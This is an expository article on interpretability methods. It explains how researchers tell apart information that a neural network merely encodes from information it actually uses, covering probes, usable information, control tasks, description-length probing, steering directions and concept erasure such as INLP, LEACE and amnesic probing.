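# Measuring how much a neural network's internal representations shape its own behaviour

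## Information a network contains and information it uses

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights fixed during training, adds the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Activations in the hidden layers, those between input and output, depend on the input, so a researcher who records them can often recover a good deal of information about it. The network may not use all of that information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the idea of representation across several sciences, mentions an image network that learned only to sort pictures into categories. On one hypothesis, its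 middle layers also contain information about the object's pose, even though a cup belongs to the same category whichever way its handle points.

The problem is to distinguish the information a network merely contains from the information that helps produce its behaviour, and if possible to measure the difference. It belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what networks do from their internal workings. A standard tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations without changing the network. Information is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can recover it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers in earlier studies were tempted to draw conclusions about the network from recoverable information without showing that the network used that information.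 Neuroscientists had already met the same difficulty with brains, and some of the clearest thinking about it comes from them.

### Carrying information

A representation, in the loose sense that prevails in machine learning, is a pattern of activations, at one layer or in part of one, that carries information about something. "Carries information" has an exact meaning here, which goes back to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It starts from entropy, the average surprise in learning the value of a variable X:

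H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and a second variable Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result with 75% accuracy, whichever way the coin lands. Before the report, the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, it is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits. The report therefore carries about 0.19 bits about the coin, perhaps less than 75% accuracy suggests. A witness who was always right or always wrong would supply the full bit, since a listener who knew the witness was always wrong could reverse the report.

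The formula is symmetric, meaning that X gives exactly as much information about Y as Y gives about X, and it does not take causation into account. Baker and colleagues point out that, in the loose sense of "represent", a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and causes and effects represent each other.

### Observing a unit and setting it

Mutual information is calculated from observations. A low barometer reading is associated with rain, so it carries information about the weather, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(rain | needle = low) is the probability of rain when the needle is observed to be low. P(rain | do(needle = low)) is the probability of rain when someone sets the needle to low, which disconnects it from whatever normally moves it and leaves every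 other mechanism unchanged.

It is hard to measure how much of its information a brain uses, because stimulating or silencing tissue usually affects whole regions at once. The measurement is easy in an artificial network, where a researcher can stop the computation at some layer, overwrite an activation with a chosen value and let the later layers run. This is called an intervention. In the plainest sense of the word, a network "uses" a representation if an intervention on that representation alone changes the output.

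Observing hidden units and setting their values can give very different results, as a very small network shows. It has two inputs, A and B, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Of its three hidden units, h1 and h3 copy A, and h2 copies B. Its task is to output A. The output unit has a weight of 1 on h1 and 0 on the other two, so the output equals h1 and is always correct.

| Unit | Information about A | Information about B | Chance that the output is 1, on observing the unit at 1 | Chance that the output is 1, on setting the unit to 1 |
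|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 bit | ½ | ½ |
| h3 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The network contains B but does not use it. An observer can read B from h2 without error, but changing h2 never changes the output. This case is fairly harmless because h2 is also uncorrelated with the output, which a careful observer would notice.

Unit h3 contains the right answer and matches the output on every run, so it shares a full bit of information with the output, but the network doesn't use it. If someone sets h3 to 1, the output still copies h1, which is 1 only half the time. Recordings can't distinguish h3 from h1, however many are collected, because the two units have the same value on every run. Distinguishing them requires an intervention or a look at the weights, though in a network of realistic size the weights seldom give such a clear answer.

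### Who receives the signal

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In the early 2000s, researchers began to train classifiers on the pattern across many voxels and found that they could often use these classifiers to tell what a person was looking at. They tended to describe this result as the discovery of a neural representation.

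de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, objected that such work quietly puts the experimenter in the position of the receiver. Shannon's scheme has a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. In a thermostat the gauge transmits, the wire is the channel and the heater receives. One heater might stay on for as long as current flows. Another might switch its state each time a current passes, so that the same current turns it on or off depending on how it stood before. Measuring the wire, however precisely, does not settle what the current conveys; for that one has to know what the heater does with it. The question for neuroscience, on this view, is what the rest of the brain can do with a signal: the cortex as receiver, in their phrase, or more generally the system as receiver.

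The best example from de-Wit and colleagues is the map of the visual field in the visual cortex. Neurons that respond to neighbouring points in a scene lie next to each other, so an observer with a scanner can work out where a stimulus was from the location of the activity. But the signals these neurons send to the rest of the brain don't include their positions, so it is unclear how a neuron elsewhere could be affected by the fact that two of them are neighbours. The maps may well make the wiring more efficient without communicating anything. De-Wit and colleagues also cite a patient known as AG, who has a massive loss of vision over part of the visual field but whose maps look normal.

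A network can also use information that an experimenter fails to detect. An encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key, and an experimenter could similarly mistake a signal the network depends on for noise.

de-Wit and colleagues go on to deny that there is any objective information at all, since information is always subject to a receiver's interpretation. This seems stronger than they need. The mutual information between the temperature and the current in the wire is a perfectly definite quantity, and it is the same whichever heater stands at the other end. What varies is whether anything comes of it. Their own pair of terms, potential and actual information, says as much and does not require giving up the formula. They also allow that the experimenter is sometimes the right receiver, as when doctors look for signs of consciousness in a patient in a coma. The same would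 hold for anyone who wants to monitor a network and does not mind whether the network uses the tell-tale signal.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They argue that the dictum is false, and they go beyond the familiar warning about correlation by first making the best case for the dictum that they can find.

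The argument is that if a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about them. If the brain holds something in a code, there must be some way to decode it. Neurons further along plausibly read the code by taking a weighted sum of the activity that reaches them, as a linear classifier does. On this view, the classifier can stand in for the brain, so whatever it finds is also available to the brain.

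The last step fails. Neuroscientists already distrusted complex nonlinear classifiers because they can extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well. Training searches all possible weighted sums for one that separates the conditions, whether or not any neuron computes that sum. In the three-unit network, for example, the weights (0, 1, 0) on the hidden units recover B perfectly. The output unit could have had these weights, but its actual weights are (1, 0, 0).

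Vision research shows that decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to what a brain region encodes. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex. Yet when Seymour and colleagues trained classifiers to decode direction from fMRI data, accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. Later work attributed this result to a bias in how the early visual areas respond to direction, which has little to do with how they encode it. Failure to decode information also doesn't show that it is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain regions in macaques, although electrode recordings showed that single neurons in those regions carry it.

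Part of this trouble comes from pooling and does not transfer to artificial networks. A voxel in V1 pools something like 40,000 neurons, whereas a network's activations are available exactly and one at a time. The classifier's greediness does transfer, because it depends only on the classifier's weights being fitted freely.

Requiring a link with behaviour does not rescue the dictum. Williams and colleagues had people sort shapes in a scanner and could decode the category from both the early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex. Only decoding from the lateral occipital cortex succeeded on trials where the person answered correctly and failed where the person answered wrongly, which suggests that only this area feeds the answer. Ritchie and colleagues count this as better evidence but still not enough, because an area can carry information that tracks what the brain uses without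 being what it uses. Similarly, h3 tracks what the network uses without being used itself. If noise sometimes flipped A before it reached the hidden layer, h3 would be wrong on exactly the runs where the output was wrong, so it would pass the test of Williams and colleagues.

Ritchie and colleagues' remedy is to test whether the geometry of the activity predicts behaviour through a psychological model. In some studies, people respond faster the further a pattern lies from the classifier's boundary. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that such results are not yet sufficient. An exact copy of the signal the brain uses would produce the same results even if the copy itself were unused, and it is hard to see how better recording could tell the two apart.

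In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two linear models to predict the activity of a face-selective brain region from the same layer of AlexNet, an image network. The models differed only in the constraints on their weights, and they predicted held-out brain data about equally well. For each model, the researchers then silenced the 1% of units in that layer that the model weighted most heavily, and measured which of 1,000 object categories AlexNet became worse at recognising. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. This is a single case with one person's brain data, and it leaves open which model is closer to the truth about the brain, but it shows that a good fit to recordings can leave the effects of an intervention largely undetermined.

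### When a state represents something

Many philosophers define representation partly by use. Smoke carries information about fire, but that does not make it represent fire to anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits this distinction to the philosopher Fred Dretske. Baker and colleagues sort current usage into three levels: states that carry information, states whose information a system could use, and states that a system does use. The strictest view they report, which they do not endorse, is that an internal state represents something only if it has a causal role in behaviour.

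In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature in the stricter sense. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves open whether each condition is necessary. He gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. A walker who navigates by the map exploits the information about the streets. Someone who can only use it to mop up milk exploits neither kind of information, even though the map affects the milk.

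Exploitation requires that a state's effect on the output depend on what the state carries information about. An experiment can show that a state affects behaviour without settling what the state represents. For example, biologists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but Baker and colleagues note that biologists still dispute whether its activity represents food or small moving things.

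Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes a narrower test, which reduces the information that an activation pattern carries about one property, leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Leaving the rest of the pattern unchanged is difficult. When a language model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "the man with the children", the same activations may carry both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence, so trying to remove one may damage the other.

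A strict definition, which counts information as a representation only if the network uses it, also excludes information that may become useful later. Engineers can retrain a network for a new task using information that it contained but never used in the old one. Similarly, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone cannot yet do anything with its meaning, but the memory will matter once they learn the language. It seems better to keep the loose sense of "representation" and to report separately whether the network uses the information.

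Different methods answer three different questions about a representation. The first is what an outside reader can recover from it. In the small network, a reader can recover the bit held in each of h1, h2 and h3. The second is whether altering the representation changes the output, which is true only of h1. The third is how much worse the system would do without the representation, which depends on how it is scored. If a fresh coin toss replaced h1 on every run, the output would match A half the time instead of always. This would be a serious loss if the score rewards reporting A, but no loss if it rewards only producing as many ones as zeros.

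## Probes: what an outside reader can extract

The usual way to find out what an outside reader can recover from a network's activations is to train one, called a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and two groups working on language arrived at it independently in the same year. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in the network at once. Much of the later work examines the ways in which a probe, unlike a thermometer, does not simply register what is there.

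### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model carries each word's part of speech. The researcher first freezes the network so that its weights no longer change, then runs thousands of sentences through it and stores the layer's activations for every word. Each word needs a label, such as noun or verb, which usually comes from text that linguists have already annotated. Next, the researcher fits a linear classifier. For each possible label, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until the correct labels receive high probability. Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on sentences not used in training, so that memorizing examples does not improve its score.

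Probes recover both A and B perfectly from the three-unit network. A probe for A can put its weight on h1, on h3, or on any mixture of the two whose weights add up to 1. All of these probes make no errors on new data, so we can't tell from their accuracy that the network uses h1.

### Why mutual information is no remedy

Part of the trouble with accuracy is that it depends on the probe, and it is tempting to get rid of the probe by asking how many bits the layer carries. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this route. Let T be the label and R the activations. A probe's average loss in bits, written H_q(T | R), can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(T | R), so every probe supplies a lower bound on the mutual information:

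I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore advised researchers to train the most accurate probe they can, even if it is complex, rather than follow the common preference for simple probes.

Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can add information about anything else. A layer's activations R are a function of the input sentence S, so they cannot carry more information about the label T than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the activations also carry no less, because a sufficiently powerful reader could recover the sentence from them. Hence I(T; R) = I(T; S) at every layer. The same holds for a network with random weights, as long as it keeps different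 sentences apart.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* uses an example to show why counting bits is a poor measure of what a reader can extract. One box takes hard logic puzzles and prints their solutions in an unfamiliar but simple code. Another prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. The serial number carries as many bits of information about the solution as the coded solution does, because a reader with unlimited powers could identify the puzzle from it and solve it.

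Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information about parts of speech BERT, a widely studied language model, adds to what fixed word vectors already supply. A fixed word vector is a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. The fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39 and BERT reduced it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages tested, though, the estimated gain was negative, in one case only just. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations determine which word they came from. The estimates fell below zero because the probes, trained on a finite amount of data, failed to extract all the information. In effect, the experiments measured the information that a particular kind of probe could extract, which turns out to be a more useful quantity than the true gain.

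### Information for a stated class of readers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this quantity a definition. Choose a class V of readers, each of which takes a value x and returns a probability for every possible y. The uncertainty about Y that remains for the best reader in the class is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

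where f[x](y) is the probability that reader f gives to the correct answer after receiving x. (The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that readers in the class can reach or approach.) The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which access to X reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ stands for no input. Xu and colleagues require that readers in V be able to ignore their input, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conditional probing* that training an ordinary probe and recording its loss on new data already estimates V-information, with the chosen kind of probe as V.

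V-information can differ from mutual information. If Y is 1 when two independent fair bits differ and 0 when they agree, the bits together determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. A linear reader can do no better than guess, so the V-information for linear readers is 0. Adding a unit that is 1 only when both bits are 1 leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the unit is a function of the two bits. But Y equals the sum of the bits minus twice the new unit, so a linear reader can now compute it, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no mutual information about a message's topic but makes the topic far easier to predict.

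The choice of V, the class of readers, determines what information counts as available. If V is very large, every layer scores the same, and if it is very small, it misses codes that the network itself can easily read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that the amount of usable information depends on how expressive the reader is as well as on the representation. A figure in bits therefore means little unless V is reported with it.

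Hewitt treats the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. He explicitly sets aside whether the network uses the property in its own predictions, since engineers may adapt the network to other tasks. That is a good reason to measure V-information, but V-information does not measure use. For linear readers, h1 and h3 each carry 1 bit about A, whether or not the network uses that information.

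### When the probe does the work

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify the word from a layer's activations can therefore score well by memorising each word's usual part of speech, even if the layer encodes no grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, and devised a way to measure the probe's skill.

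The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. The tags follow the same proportions as real parts of speech but have no linguistic content, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, made little difference to selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost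 no loss of accuracy on real tags.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best possible solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control itself. Its method queries the language model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control tasks rest on the assumption that the activations cannot contain the random tags. But each tag depends only on the word, which the activations do encode, so a high control score need not come from the probe itself.

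A control can rule out only the shortcuts that the researcher thought to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity, a large margin over the control, to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be right, but the encoded property may still have no effect on the output.

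Accuracy also leaves out how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by turning probing into a problem of communication. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the online code, she sends a first block of t₁ labels without any help from a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels:

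L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | its activations)

Here p_i is the probe after i rounds of training. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits to send. In the other version, the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, so a complicated probe takes more bits.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Code length gave the correct ranking, with shorter codes for the real tags than for the random ones (163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code, and 173 against 302 with the online code). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, and accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight of them and code length for none.

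Their method also separated trained networks from random ones better than accuracy did, with an exception that they do not discuss. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for a randomly initialised one (54.3 kilobits). The online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, compared with 65).

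### Beyond a baseline

Researchers often judge a representation by how far a probe on it outperforms a probe on a simpler baseline, such as fixed word vectors. This can mislead when the representation and the baseline contain different information. Hewitt imagines a representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word has an unusual role. In his example sentence, a probe on the word vectors gets 75% of the tags right and a probe on this representation gets 25%. The representation scores 50 points below the baseline and so appears useless, even though it supplies exactly the tags that the word vectors miss.

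Conditional probing gives the probe both at once. One probe receives the baseline B together with the representation R, another receives B alone, and the difference between their scores is the result. In Hewitt's example it is 100% minus 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the score is the probe's loss in bits, the method estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors. In the ordinary comparison, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the later layers keep the information that depends on context and lose only what was already available from the word vectors. Conditioning made no difference for named entities or sentiment.

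Each of these repairs removes a real fault, but they do not converge on a single answer. Researchers have applied all of them to parts of speech in the first and second layers of ELMo:

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Layer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity of the same probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
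| Variational code length (Voita and Titov) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | First |
| V-information beyond the word vectors (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | First, barely |

The studies use different probes and some different text, but the selectivity and accuracy in the table come from the same probe on the same data and still rank the layers in opposite orders. The measures test different aspects of what an outside reader can extract, and none of them measures how the rest of ELMo uses either layer.

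### A reader built like the network

De-Wit and colleagues argued that the proper receiver of the brain's signals is the brain itself. If the same is true of a neural network, the natural choice of V is the class of readers that the network contains. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as a component in order to estimate how much information that component could extract.

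They applied it to the attention heads of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different word positions. A head gives every pair of words i and j a score,

α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j)

where r_i and r_j are the activations for the two words, and K and Q are matrices of weights. It then converts the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The probe has the same form and size, but its K and Q start from random values, and training adjusts them until the attention weights trace the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

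The average English sentence in the data contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. It extracted much less from an untrained network of the same design, so training had made the syntax accessible to this kind of probe. An earlier probe, which required K and Q to be equal, recovered at most 23 bits and so underestimated what an attention head could extract.

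Of these methods, this one comes closest to treating the network as the reader. The experimenter no longer picks V for convenience, and information counts only if an attention head could read it. But the experimenter still picks the weights. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's own heads with their trained weights, none produced attention that strongly resembled a syntax tree. BERT might still use syntax, since several heads could process it together. The result does show that the 28.0 bits are an upper limit on what one head could extract, and Pimentel and colleagues say they do not know how much less the real heads extract.

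The three-unit network has the same gap, since its output unit could have read B but does not. The architecture limits a component to the functions it could compute with some setting of its weights, but the trained network has only one setting. If the probe's weights were fixed at that setting, there would be nothing left to train. The probe would be the component, and a researcher would have to test how changing the component's input affects the output.

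### The direction a probe finds

A probe's weights also define a direction in activation space. Researchers use such directions for steering, adding them to the activations to push the output one way. Many directions may predict a property about equally well, so the one a probe learns can depend on details of the fitting. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) examined one such detail, regularisation, which penalises large weights.

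Their probes predict a number instead of a category. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The effect is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on each component is

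w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that component and the target, σ² is the variance along it, and n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a component that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the target will still covary slightly with it by chance. If the component has standard deviation σ and the target has standard deviation 1, this covariance is typically about σ/√n for n examples. With 8,000 examples and σ = 0.01, ordinary least squares gives the component a weight of about 1.1. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 shrinks that weight about 12,500 times, because λ/n is 1.25 and the component's variance is only 0.0001. A large weight on a component that barely varies adds little to the probe's prediction but dominates the probe's direction,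 so a push along that direction can fall almost entirely on components the network does not respond to.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, a language model, they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people at the last token of each person's name. For pairs of people, they then replaced the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's. The other network was a small transformer that predicts the symbols produced by a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities can be calculated exactly, so the correct output after any intervention is known.

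The comparison method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training on the results of interventions, without considering how well the direction predicts the property. The table gives mean squared errors at the ridge penalty that produced the lowest error after intervention.

| Network | Method | Error in predicting the property | Error of the output after intervention | Angle to the DAS direction or plane |
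|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe predicted best but was nearly useless for intervention. In Llama-2-7B, intervening with it gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening at all. Emneby and colleagues then used DAS to check whether some other combination of the probe's 100 most heavily weighted components would work, but it found none that changed the output.

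Testing on new data, the standard safeguard in probing, revealed the problem in only one of the networks. In a separate run on Llama-2-7B with a fifth of the data held out, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, yet steering with it still had almost no effect. Sampling noise cannot fully explain this result, because the main experiment covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held more than 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A variance that small looks like rounding error, but the paper does not identify its source.

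In Llama-2-7B, the best ridge direction had little overlap with the top principal component, even though the variance along that component was some 6,700 times larger than along the ridge direction. Ridge regression therefore does not simply favour whatever varies most. Increasing the penalty reduced the error after intervention only up to a point, beyond which the error rose again.

The evidence comes from one language model and one toy network. The theory covers probes that predict numbers, but most probes are classifiers. Even the best ridge direction removed only about half of the error in Llama-2-7B. Regularisation also cannot distinguish a signal from an exact copy. In the three-unit network, h1 and h3 have the same variance and the same covariance with A, so a ridge probe would put half of its weight on a unit that does nothing.

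Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Prediction error on the training data rises steadily with the penalty, so minimizing that error alone would mean using no penalty. The ridge directions in the table were fitted to recordings, but selecting them from about a dozen candidates required interventions, so their success is not evidence that recordings alone would have found them.

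## Removing or rewriting one property

Researchers can edit activations along the directions a probe finds and measure how the output changes. Suppose BERT is predicting the verb in "The boy with the keys locks the door". If it relies on a representation of the subject's number, removing that information should give "locks" and "lock" similar probabilities, and rewriting singular as plural should make "lock" more likely than "locks". The edit must change only the subject's number, which is hard to achieve.

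### Projecting a property out

Subtracting from the activations x the part that lies along a linear probe's weights w makes the probe's weighted sum, w · x, zero for every input:

x′ = x − w (w · x) / (w · w)

Geometrically, this projects x onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero. The projection disables that probe, but a newly trained one can often detect the property along another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

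Removing a property repeatedly can do a lot of damage. Suppose a layer has two units. A noun's number z is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and an unrelated property a is also 1 or −1, independently of z. The first unit's activation is a and the second's is a + z. The best linear probe for z subtracts the first activation from the second, so its weight vector is w = (−1, 1).

| a | Number | Original activations | After one projection | After two projections | After LEACE |
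|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plural | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | Singular | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | Plural | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | Singular | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

After the first projection, a new probe that answers "plural" whenever the activations exceed 1 is still right in three cases out of four. A second projection removes the remaining information about number, but it also removes other information.

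The last column shows a method that needs only one step. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, on any convex measure of loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the property and every activation. Of all the linear edits that achieve this (with a constant shift allowed), LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a property with two values, and activations whose covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, its formula reduces to

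x′ = x − c [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)

where μ is the average activation vector and c lists the covariance of each activation with the property. The fraction is the reading of a least-squares probe, up to a constant factor. LEACE subtracts that reading along c, the direction in which the average plural differs from the average singular. In the example, c is (0, 1) and the fraction equals x₂ − x₁, which is z. Subtracting z from the second unit leaves (a, a), so the number is gone and a is intact. The direction along which a probe best reads a property can therefore differ from the direction in which the property shifts the activations, and INLP goes wrong here by subtracting along the first.

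*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that projecting out the difference between two class averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the other relations between words less. In the example, this projection would give (a, 0), which also works, but the mean squared distance the points move is twice that of LEACE.

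Both INLP and LEACE leave information behind. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender bias. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They also warn that gender may be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore separates erasure over all the data from erasure within each task group. It also notes that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal. For example, suppose the activation is 0 for every singular, 1 for three-quarters of the plurals and −3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies all the singulars and three-quarters of the plurals.

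### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT uses a linguistic property. They removed the property from BERT's last layer with INLP, passed the edited activations to the step that predicts words, and measured how far accuracy fell. Because any large edit might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control.

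In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time before any edit. Each of its activation vectors has 768 numbers.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
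| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing them improved word prediction very slightly. This result covers only the final step from the last layer to the predicted word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed the boundaries from earlier layers, removing them from the middle layers affected word prediction somewhat.

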